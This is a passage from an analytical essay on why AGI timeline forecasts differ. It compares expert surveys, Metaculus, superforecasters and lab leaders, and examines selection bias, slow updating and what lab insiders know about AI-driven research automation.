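| Cybernews, AGI | Some researchers think so | 23 of 103 said that AGI, so defined, already exists |

The LEAP row is a rough judgement, because the tasks in a benchmark aren't a fair sample of any occupation. But OpenAI's own figures for Astra also include 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, both well below 90%.

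The definitions also differ on whether one system has to do everything. Around the same time, OpenAI presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics. An unreleased, more capable model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with abilities that several systems showed together. Metaculus requires a single system to pass all of its tests, while HLMI only requires that machines can do the work, so a company could reach HLMI with a collection of specialised models.

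Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a list of ten very different tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up. They agreed that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Critics and supporters of the AGI claim could settle their argument with such a list if both accepted it beforehand.

Nobody can score an AGI prediction without a definition of AGI. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital, ends its nine predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI for this prediction, although it grades its own predictions every year and checks every condition of those that have several. It marked two of its ten predictions from the year before as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.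 "AGI 2027" could already count as correct under Cybernews' definition but would almost certainly fail under ESPAI's.

The dispute is strong evidence that people give different dates because they are answering different questions. It also gives some support to the incentives explanation, because Huang sells the chips that run AI and Brockman sells the model. But 23 researchers in the Cybernews poll also said that AGI exists, and most of them probably had no such incentive.

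### Where the order holds

The usual order holds across the lab leaders' dates and the medians of the largest and best-documented sources, ESPAI, LEAP and Metaculus. It fails for the medians of smaller surveys with easier or less precise definitions of AGI, such as the surveys by Cybernews and the Institute for Security and Technology.

The order doesn't hold reliably for individuals. If the toy model is roughly right and 17% of researchers expect HLMI by 2031, more than 3,000 of the nearly 20,000 people AI Impacts contacted would give a date that early. A journalist could easily find a professor who agrees with Sam Altman and a start-up founder who disagrees with him.

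The gap between researchers and lab leaders can vary widely depending on which headline numbers are compared. The ESPAI researchers' date for full automation of labour, 2098, is 71 years later than Musk's 2027. Cybernews' date for researchers, 2029, is one year earlier than Hassabis's 2030.

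## Who answers surveys, forecasts on platforms and joins labs

Every AGI date so far comes from people who chose to give one. Researchers can ignore a survey invitation, Metaculus users pick which questions to forecast, and people choose whether to work at an AI company. If those who opt in expect AGI earlier or later than those who don't, the group's date shifts without anyone learning anything new.

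### Who replies to the researcher surveys

ESPAI's response rate fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 472 of the 2,052 replies, nearly a quarter, came from people the team had invited by mistake. AI Impacts lists a 20% exclusion rate as a weakness of a rival survey, though excluding people who never belonged in the sample is reasonable.

Rates like these are ordinary. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. But the results can still be biased if the people who reply differ from those who don't. A commenter called lilly made this objection under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results. Lilly argued that many AI researchers aren't worried about AI,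 so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently.

The toy model of the research field shows roughly how much uneven response rates could shift the median date. If ESPAI's 2042 date for HLMI is the median respondent's date, and researchers with later dates are half as likely to reply as those with earlier ones, then the whole field has two researchers with a later date for every one with an earlier date. The median researcher's wait is then 18 × e^0.43 ≈ 28 years, which gives 2052. If researchers with earlier dates are instead half as likely to reply, the same calculation gives 2036.

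AI Impacts tried to prevent this kind of bias before measuring it. It kept the invitation vague, and in 2023 it also wrote to each researcher individually, paid respondents $50 and sent several reminders. The reminders probably raised the response rate the most. In 2022, 8–9% of recipients replied to the first invitations, and reminders brought the total to about 17%. Grace, who runs the survey, also varied the organisations named in those invitations, including one known for its concern about AI risk. This made no systematic difference, but she changed other things at the same time and doesn't regard it as a careful experiment.

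The team then checked the 2023 answers for signs of bias. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even for the most-skipped question, about when machines could replace AI researchers, 90% answered. So respondents weren't quitting at the questions about distant milestones.

This doesn't cover people who looked at the questions and left without answering any, about 15% of those who opened the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who fear AI will destroy humanity, and that some ask respondents to assume HLMI will exist.

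In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Only 12 people used it, and two mentioned their opinions. One didn't want to help campaigns to slow AI, and the other thought long-term risks were drawing attention away from present problems. AI Impacts suggests that opinions might account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though it doubts the figure is that high. That would be about 1,800 people, more than the 1,580 whose answers the team analysed.

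AI Impacts says that non-respondents whose views differ from respondents' would have a small effect on the result. They would make up only 9% of everyone invited, and the other non-respondents might hold the same views as respondents. Even if all 9% thought HLMI would never come, the combined date would move from 2042 to about 2045.

For the 2023 wave, the team also looked up public details of many non-respondents and compared them with respondents. Most groups replied at similar rates. The main exceptions were women, who replied at 66% of the overall rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia, who replied at 84% of it.

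Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so the survey didn't mainly attract people committed to AGI as a cause. However, AI Impacts designed its strongest check to defend its figures on human extinction, and it doesn't test the dates. When AI Impacts excluded everyone who had thought more than a little about the social effects of such machines, the median estimate of extinction risk stayed at 5%. Repeating this analysis for the HLMI date would show whether enthusiasts make that date earlier.

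Müller and Bostrom took a more direct approach in their 2012–13 survey, published as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They pressed 28 non-respondents for their views, and three answered.

Three answers are too few to show whether nonrespondents expected HLMI earlier or later than respondents did. If 70% of nonrespondents expected it later than the median respondent, there would still be a 22% chance that at least two of three drawn at random gave an earlier date. Reliably detecting a 70–30 split takes nearly 50 answers, and with only three of every 28 people answering, Müller and Bostrom would have had to follow up with more than 400. The three who answered were also not a random sample, since 25 others ignored the same request.

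### The missing lab staff

ESPAI's invitation list also leaves people out. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers think staff at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues ESPAI samples. A researcher who moves to such a company and stops publishing drops out of the pool. If she expected AGI early, her move makes the surveyed group's date a little later and adds an early forecast to those at the labs.

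Missing researchers at frontier labs probably has a small effect on the survey's date. If one in ten AI researchers worked at a frontier lab, ESPAI reached none of them, and they all expected HLMI before 2040, including them would move the survey's date from 2042 to about 2040. The table compares this shift with the other corrections, all using the toy model's assumption about how widely researchers' dates vary.

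| Assumption about who is missing | HLMI date for the whole field |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (the published date) | 2042 |
| Lab staff, a tenth of the field, who all expect HLMI before 2040 | 2040 |
| A tenth of non-respondents, who think HLMI will never come | 2045 |
| Researchers with early dates reply half as often | 2036 |
| Researchers with late dates reply half as often | 2052 |

The earliest of these dates is still six years later than Metaculus' 2030 date for the first general AI system. Halving one side's response rate also introduces a stronger bias than AI Impacts measured for any group, although people's opinions might have a larger effect on whether they reply than their sex or education.

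The checks from 2023 may not hold for 2024, when the response rate was a third lower. The forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier between those waves. A change in who replied could have caused the whole shift only if researchers who expect HLMI late had become about 30% less likely to reply, relative to the others, than a year before.

### Differences by background

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The gap was about 11 years in 2023, down from 44 in 2016.

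AI Impacts points out that a perfectly representative survey would give a slightly earlier date, because researchers with Asian first degrees also reply less often. If they were half of the people invited, they would be 42% of respondents. Their dates differ from other researchers' by 11 years, so correcting those eight percentage points moves the overall date by less than a year. The correction for women is smaller because they are about one in ten of the researchers invited. Even if their dates were ten years later than men's, the overall date would move by about four months.

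The mix of respondents' backgrounds can matter more over time. If the Asian-educated share rose from 40% to 60%, the survey's date would move about two years earlier even if no one changed their forecast.

Where people publish seems to matter less. The 2023 survey expanded from two conferences to five and added a journal, and respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. Being highly cited also made little difference in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the hundred most-cited AI authors and members of the Greek association for AI both gave a median of 2050.

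Nobody has a good explanation for the 11-year Asian difference. The two groups publish at the same venues and answer the same question, and there is no obvious reason one would know more about AI. The difference is nearly as large as the 12 years between ESPAI's date and Metaculus's, so a gap of that size doesn't have to come from knowledge or money.

### Optimists in the field

AI Impacts thinks optimists are over-represented among people who publish predictions about AI, and that this makes the published dates too early by something like decades. Sarma and colleagues repeat the point as one limitation of expert surveys.

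People who publish predictions have passed through two filters. They chose to work on AI, and they volunteered a date in a book, a talk or an interview. Someone who expects AGI to be a century away has less to announce. ESPAI mostly avoids the second filter because it writes to everyone at its venues and asks them all for a date. AI Impacts' estimate is therefore better suited to correcting dates from an executive's interview or a newspaper's collection of expert quotes than to correcting ESPAI's.

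The best evidence for a bias that large is the 18-year difference Grace reported in 2015 between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. If moving from general AI work into AGI research goes with an 18-year shift, entering AI in the first place might go with a similar one. This is a guess, since no comparison in that collection shows what the same people would have believed if they had gone into chemistry instead.

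Comparisons between experts and the public give conflicting results. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts, as AI Impacts' argument implies. But in Walsh's survey, readers of the poker article gave an earlier date than the experts. Those readers had chosen to click on an article about an AI's success, so they were self-selected too.

The data are old. Every prediction in Grace's collection is more than a decade old, and Müller and Bostrom's answers are about 14 years old. Their paper does give dates for each group separately:

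| Group | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance (median) | 50% chance (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of AGI conferences | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |

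The AGI attendees' median date was ten years earlier than the most-cited authors'. But the two groups' means were almost identical, because a few people in each named extremely late years (the form allowed anything up to the year 5000). The groups also agreed closely on the year by which HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving. So the typical AGI attendee differed from other experts mainly over how long HLMI would take if it didn't come quickly.

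OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist in 2012, so knowing their secrets or owning their shares can't explain why AGI conference attendees gave earlier dates. The most likely cause is selection, or perhaps the attendees' influence on one another.

Applying these old differences to today's dates gives a rough idea of how much selection could explain. Counting from 2012, the AGI attendees expected to wait 28 years and the most-cited authors 38, so the attendees' wait was 26% shorter. The 2018 comparison by Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a larger effect, with attendees of the human-level AI conference expecting to wait less than half as long as similar people elsewhere. Shortening ESPAI's 18-year wait by the same proportions gives:

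- with the 2012 difference: 18 × 0.74 ≈ 13 years, or 2038
- with the 2018 difference: 18 × 0.46 ≈ 8 years, or 2033

The lab leaders' dates, restated for HLMI, came to about 2034, which leaves a gap of eight years after matching the milestone. Selection as strong as in 2012 would explain about half of that gap, and selection as strong as in 2018 would explain all of it. But attendees of an AGI conference aren't a sample of people who work at AI companies, let alone of those who run them.

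### Who forecasts AGI on platforms

About 1,900 people have forecast the date of the first general AI system on Metaculus, but the question page doesn't give their jobs, where they live, or how many have worked in AI.

People who forecast AGI on these platforms first chose to join a site for people who enjoy forecasting, then chose this question from all the others. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 has more reason to answer than someone who expects it in 2080, because she could earn points for accuracy within a few years instead of decades. The crowd should therefore include a larger share of people with early dates than a random sample of equally able forecasters would.

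The way Metaculus combines forecasts probably adds a third filter. Recent forecasts count for more, so people who follow AI news and often revise their dates have more influence than people who forecast once and left. For example, half of the 1,900 forecasters might still be active, with each abandoned forecast counting a fifth as much as a fresh one. If everyone who left had given a later date than everyone who stayed, the unweighted median would fall at the border between the two groups. The weighted median would fall at about the 60th percentile of the active group, so the published date would be earlier even if nobody had revised a forecast.

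Metaculus users are also more interested in the subject than surveyed researchers are. In the 2023 ESPAI, 7.6% of those who answered the question had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, which would be about 210 people if everyone who took the survey had answered it. All 1,900 Metaculus users thought about it enough to draw a probability curve over future dates. It isn't clear whether interest makes people's forecasts more accurate or only earlier, since people can become interested in AGI because they expect it soon.

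The Samotsvety group helps separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of interest in AI, because its members have good forecasting records, as superforecasters do, but chose to work on AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the group's median AGI date in 2023 as 2043 and Metaculus' as 2039. In October 2022, the superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute recruited for the XPT, a tournament covering many different dangers, gave 2060. Samotsvety's date was therefore 17 years earlier than the superforecasters' and only four years later than Metaculus'.

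ChatGPT came out between those forecasts, which could explain part of the difference. But Metaculus' date moved only from 2040 to 2039 over roughly the same period. If superforecasters had reacted to ChatGPT no more strongly than Metaculus users did, their date would still have been about 16 years later than Samotsvety's. They may have reacted more strongly, since people who already expected AGI fairly soon had less reason to be surprised. The two groups also may not have had exactly the same milestone in mind.

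Forecasters with proven records gave dates 17 years apart depending on how they came to the question, so it is also hard to treat platforms as a neutral way to settle the disagreement between researchers and lab leaders.

### Who joins the labs

Nobody seems to have surveyed people joining labs about when they expect AGI, so the evidence that they expected it early before they joined is indirect.

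Part of the difference comes from the companies' goals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all say they aim to build general human-level AI or something close to it. Taking a job there doesn't prove that somebody believes in the goal, since people may also join for the good pay and large computers. But belief in the goal probably mattered more when these companies were small and risky.

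The early dates given by AGI conference attendees are the closest thing to a measurement of this selection effect. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between industry staff and academics in LEAP, which is evidence against it. But few of the panelists worked at the best-known labs, and those who did were "key technical staff", who may differ from the typical employee. Industry as a whole may also select much more weakly than the labs do, because many people who work on AI at a bank or a phone company have no reason to care when AGI arrives.

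The founders of Mechanize give late dates for AGI, a reminder that founders can be attracted by the size of the goal or the profit along the way without thinking the goal is near.

Interviews with lab staff after they join can't establish what they believed before. To separate the effect of who joins from the effect of what they learn there, somebody would have to ask researchers for their AGI dates before they apply for jobs, and again a year or two later. The study would compare researchers who never apply to a lab, applicants whom labs reject, and applicants whom labs hire. Rejected applicants also wanted the job, but they never see the unreleased models or receive shares. The figures below are invented to show how such a study would work.

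| Group | Median date before applying | Median date two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Never applied | 2046 | 2045 |
| Applied, rejected | 2038 | 2037 |
| Applied, hired | 2036 | 2032 |

At the end, lab staff give AGI dates 13 years earlier than researchers who never applied. Eight of those years come from who applies, and two come from whom the labs choose. After hiring, the staff's dates moved four years earlier and everyone else's moved one year earlier, so the remaining three years come from working at a lab. This could be because of what the staff learnt there, or because they had a growing financial interest in believing AGI is near. Asking the same people again after they leave, when they can no longer profit, would help to distinguish these explanations.

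Such a study needn't be large, because it compares people with their own earlier answers. If researchers' dates vary as widely as in the toy model, a comparison of two separate groups needs about 190 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a wait for AGI that is a quarter shorter. The study would need only about 50 in each group if each person's answer changes over two years by about half as much as people differ from one another.

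AI Impacts may already have half of the data, the dates people gave before joining a lab. In 2023, 1,714 researchers gave HLMI dates, and if 3% of them have since moved to a frontier lab, that is about 51 people. The public file is anonymised, so only AI Impacts could contact them, and only if it kept a record linking names to answers. A repeat survey is possible, since Zhang and colleagues questioned 49 researchers in both 2016 and 2019. The labs would also have to let their staff answer, and the respondents would again be self-selected.

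## How fast each source changes its dates

Very few people have given an AGI date twice in the same survey, so most evidence on how opinions change comes from asking one group and then a similar group a year or more later. The table shows median dates from the researcher surveys beside those from the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system.

| When | AI researchers, human-level AI | Metaculus, first general AI system |
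|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2019–20 | 2060 | About 2070 |
| Mid to late 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2040 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2039 |
| Turn of 2024–25 | 2042 | About 2031 |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 |
| June 2026 | – | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | – | November 2030 |

The researchers' date for 2019–20 comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used an easier definition than HLMI. The others are ESPAI's HLMI dates.

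For the 2022 ESPAI, Portfolio gives 2059 and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2060. The difference may only be rounding, since the paper also gives a wait of 37 years, which from mid-2022 would end in mid-2059.

In 2020, the usual order didn't hold. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus users expected AGI in about 50 years, roughly ten years later than researchers expected a harder milestone. 80,000 Hours calls the 50-year figure a median in one place and a mean in another, and a mean is usually later. Even so, Metaculus users clearly weren't giving much earlier dates than researchers.

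By the end of October 2022, the Metaculus date had dropped by 30 years. ChatGPT came out a month later, so it can't have caused this change. Researchers surveyed in summer 2022 gave almost the same date as in 2016, but in the next survey, in October 2023, the HLMI date dropped by 12 or 13 years. The researchers therefore seem to have reacted at least a year later than the forecasters, as the slow-updating explanation predicts.

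It also predicts that the gap will then narrow. In late 2022 the researchers' date was about 20 years later than Metaculus's. Metaculus gave 2039 at some point in 2023 and about 2031 by early 2025, so the gap had probably narrowed to between eight and 16 years by October 2023.

### Why distant dates move so much

The researchers' forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less than this 13-year shift in 15 months. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later.

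The same shift in opinion could explain both changes. The wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. If researchers cut every wait by a third, a task that was six and a half years away in mid-2022 would be a little over four years away in October 2023, and its date would move from 2029 to 2028. The same proportional cut moves a near date by one year and a distant one by about 12, so a change of many years in a distant date doesn't by itself show that a group is updating quickly.

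Near and distant dates don't always move together, though. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers moved their date for AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller from 2059 to 2034, but put human-level AI two years later than before. The 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues questioned both times also gave a later date for human-level AI, though not significantly later, despite three years of rapid progress in language models.

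AI researchers were also slow to notice what AI could already do. In 2022, they thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023, they moved this date to 2025, although 80,000 Hours argues that AI could perhaps already do it in 2023.

### The delay before publication

ESPAI's 2023 fieldwork ended on 24 October, and the team posted a preprint ten weeks later, on 5 January 2024. Researchers answered the next round in December 2024. AI Impacts was still describing the results as "coming soon" on 31 October 2025, and the team published them in September 2026, 21 months after the fieldwork. Zhang and colleagues took even longer. They collected most of their answers in autumn 2019, and their paper is dated June 2022. LEAP's wave on AGI came out within weeks.

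For 32 months, the newest ESPAI date available outside the team was 2047. A reader who compared it with Metaculus in June 2026 would have seen a gap of 14 years. With the team's unpublished date of 2042, the gap would have been nine years, so the publishing delay accounted for about a third of the apparent disagreement.

### Bringing the 2042 date up to 2026

The December 2024 answers were 22 months old by October 2026. One way to estimate what the researchers would say now is to extend their recent changes. The last two steps were 12 years (from 2059 to 2047) and five years (from 2047 to 2042), and each took about 14 months. The result depends on which pattern one extends:

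| What researchers did after December 2024 | Their HLMI date in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kept moving at the average pace of both steps | 2029 |
| Kept moving at the pace of the second step | 2034 |
| Kept cutting the wait by a quarter every 14 months | 2038 |
| Kept making each step about 40% of the one before | 2039 |
| Followed Metaculus, which ended up about where it started | 2042 |

Extrapolating from the first step alone would put HLMI in 2023, before the researchers had answered. Continuing the second step's pace also gives an odd result, because the forecast HLMI date would equal the current date in early 2028. Researchers would then have to say that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people.

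Two steps are very little to extrapolate from, and the first may have been exceptional. AI Impacts describes the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys as eventful, and they included the one-time surprise of ChatGPT's launch. In the six years before the 2022 survey, the date had moved by only a year or two.

FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds. If researchers expect to give an earlier date next year, they should give it today. Extending the trend therefore assumes that researchers react late and in a predictable direction, which is what the exercise is supposed to help test.

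Newer surveys don't settle the matter. The Cybernews poll that Playtech reported gives a date of about 2029, while LEAP's experts give 2050 or later, and neither survey used the HLMI definition. The best guess for what ESPAI's researchers would say now is probably a date between 2034 and 2039, but the next round could easily give 2042 again.

### Why the Metaculus date moved later in 2025

Between early 2025 and February 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2031 to 2033, and the date by which forecasters gave it a 25% chance moved from 2027 to 2029. AI models improved quickly during that year, so the shift to later dates looks backwards.

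Part of the change can happen even if forecasters learn only that AGI hasn't arrived yet. Suppose that at the start of 2025 they saw a 10% chance that AGI would arrive within the year. When it didn't, they had to spread that 10% over the later years. The new median is the date by which they had previously given AGI a 55% chance of arriving. If that probability was rising by about five percentage points a year at that stage, the median moves a year later, which is half of the change on Metaculus.

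The other half probably reflects real disappointment, because forecasters elsewhere moved the same way. On FutureSearch's chart, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Daniel Kokotajlo and Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland all moved their dates later. Only one person moved earlier during 2025. Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risk, explained the trend in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report of a Guardian article from January 2026. He said that people had realised how uneven AI's performance was, and that real-world inertia would delay wholesale change.

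The wording of the Metaculus question may also have mattered. A system has to pass every test, so the date depends on whichever test AI passes last. As exams and programming problems became easier for AI, assembling the model Ferrari would have become the main obstacle, and better language models do little to remove it. But the wording can't have been the main influence over the longer run. Between October 2022 and October 2026, the date for this question moved ten years earlier, while the date for the easier question, which has no physical test, moved only from 2028 to 2027.

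The crowd's date could also have moved later because the group of forecasters changed. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI. If some of the keenest lost interest during a disappointing year, the date would have moved later even if nobody changed their mind. This is a guess, because there is no public count of who joined and left the question.

The date moved back to 2030 between June and October 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in that period, though other events could also have moved the date. Changes of two years in either direction seem normal for this question, so any comparison with a survey depends on which month's forecast is used.

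Metaculus wasn't the fastest source to change its dates in 2026 either. Its median was the same in June as in February, while FutureSearch found that everyone on its own chart who updated between January and April had moved to an earlier date.

### Panels and full-time forecasters

LEAP hasn't published AGI dates that the same people gave at two different times, but it has asked them twice how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panelists answered on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

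The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers that panelists gave in summer 2025 with those they gave in April and May 2026:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Over nine months, superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did and closed half the gap between the two groups. In 2025, superforecasters most often said AI would be the technology of the decade. By 2026, they most often said it would be the technology of the century, as experts already did.

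Most individuals barely moved, however. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. They moved in opposite directions over the same nine months of news, so people must differ in how they interpret evidence as well as in how quickly they notice it.

All three groups underestimated short-term progress. When the spring survey opened, METR's record for task length at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the groups expected it to reach 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an Anthropic model that scored 3 hours and 6 minutes.

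Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project revises its forecasts far more often than any survey. Its best-known work, the scenario AI 2027, describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The group has changed its dates in both directions:

| Published | Forecast by | Milestone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 to 2028 |
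| December 2025 | The group's new model | Full automation of coding | 3–5 years later |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | "Automated Coder" | Late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | "Automated Coder" | Early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Lifland | "Superhuman AI Researcher" | About 2030 to 2027 |

The group's date had already changed before it published its scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

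Some of the changes came from new methods. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the December revision largely to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The April revision came from both new methods and new evidence. Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a new version of METR's measurements, results from three new models and a faster estimated growth rate. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. He had assumed this would need AI that could do three-year tasks, but he cut this to one year because one model impressed him.

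The November revision followed a METR report on the pace of work inside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but complained that people were only making up for their earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same pace for months. If he is right, even professional AI forecasters can be months late in changing their dates.

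Frequent revision doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. Kokotajlo expected the intelligence explosion in 2027, then moved his date to 2028, and the group's forecast for autonomous coding later slipped to the early 2030s. In November 2026 he announced that the explosion would probably happen in 2027, the same date he had given two years earlier.

### Whether executives' dates stay fixed

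A forecaster who is always too optimistic will keep saying AGI is the same number of years away, so the predicted year will move later, while a correct prediction would stay the same. The table compares an earlier and a later statement from each of four lab leaders.

| Leader | Earlier statement | Later statement | How far the date moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | 2010: AGI as a 20-year project, so about 2030 | January 2026: 50% chance by the end of the decade | Not at all in 16 years |
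| Sam Altman | October 2025: an AI researcher by 2028 | June 2026: AI that can design its successors by March 2028 | Not at all in eight months |
| Dario Amodei | August 2023: two to three years away | January 2026: possibly one to two years away | 17 months later in 29 months |
| Elon Musk | March 2024: AI smarter than any one person in 2025 | January 2026: the same by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | One to two years later in 22 months |

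Musk's case is the clearest because he used nearly the same milestone both times. His 2025 date passed, and he replaced it with one that was again a year or two away. He has also given a longer timeline, writing in May 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029.

Amodei's expected wait shortened by only about a year over nearly two and a half years, so his predicted date moved later. Some of that slip could come from his describing a harder milestone. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a model that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and by 2024 he was describing one smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

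Hassabis's date has changed the least, though his original date comes from his own recollection. He told Patel in February 2024 that DeepMind had begun in 2010 as a 20-year project and was on track. Altman's date is a recent company target, so he has had little time to miss it. His previous statements were vaguer, but if anything his date has moved earlier. In May 2023, he and two colleagues wrote that AI could conceivably exceed experts in most fields within ten years, and by 2025 he expected AGI before January 2029.

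A forecaster can honestly predict the same wait for AGI year after year. Someone who sees a one-in-three chance of AGI every year will always put the median wait at about 1.7 years. Two years without AGI aren't much evidence against that estimate, since they would have a 44% chance (2/3 × 2/3) if it were right. But six such years would have only a 9% chance, so a forecaster who still predicts the same wait after six years should doubt the one-in-three estimate.

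Researchers and these two executives have moved their dates towards each other, and the researchers have moved theirs much further. In October 2023, ESPAI's date was about 21 years later than the middle of Amodei's range. By December 2024, it was about 15 years later than the 2026 or 2027 he was then naming, and nearly all of that change came from the researchers. 80,000 Hours thinks company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic.

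### How much of the gap is slow updating

If the 2034–2039 estimate is right, the age of the ESPAI survey probably explains between a quarter and two-thirds of its 12-year gap with Metaculus. The difference in milestone could explain most of the rest. The earlier rough correction for HLMI's extra difficulty moves the Metaculus date to about 2036 and the lab leaders' dates to 2034, both within the estimated range. The corrections for survey age and milestone are guesses, but together they can account for most of the disagreement between ESPAI and the other two sources.

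Old answers and slow updating don't explain most of the gap between LEAP and Metaculus. LEAP's experts answered in May 2026, and a month later the Metaculus date was 17 years earlier than theirs. By October it was 19 years earlier, so old answers account for only two of those 19 years. Slow updating could explain the rest only if the experts had ignored several years of news, even though the institute was regularly questioning them about AI.

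Recent news may also narrow the gap between forecasts less than one would expect. Epoch AI reviewed how well forecasters had predicted AI progress during 2025 and found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups largely agreed about what AI would do over the next year. They disagreed about how far such progress was from HLMI, and another year of benchmark results can leave that disagreement unchanged.

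## What lab staff know that outsiders do not

Private information can explain the executives' early dates only if lab staff know enough that outsiders don't, and know it for long enough. Several disclosures in 2026 show what insiders knew and how long before the public they knew it.

### What insiders see first

The most obvious advantage is access to unreleased models. Anthropic let the evaluation organisation METR study its internal data and interview its staff from mid-August to late October for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three recent models that Anthropic hadn't released. Their training had ended in July, August–September and September–October.

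Companies also measure how much of their research AI now does. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which it compiles from Slack messages and other work records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's model Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, and did none of it fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that the number is hard to check because companies have no standard method for measuring this and Anthropic used AI to rate AI's work.

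Other internal tests depend on material that outsiders don't have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) examines 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen an unproductive direction. The company showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate model, which could see how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The company chose moments when the researcher had erred, so the test tracks improvement but doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

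OpenAI similarly said on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct its work.

Insiders also know the training plans. In May 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded from public evidence that it was "too early to tell" whether AI progress had sped up. One reason was that Anthropic's Mythos model might have improved so much only because of an unusually large, one-off increase in training compute. Anthropic's staff could have told Todd whether this was so. Six months later METR, which had seen the internal data, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

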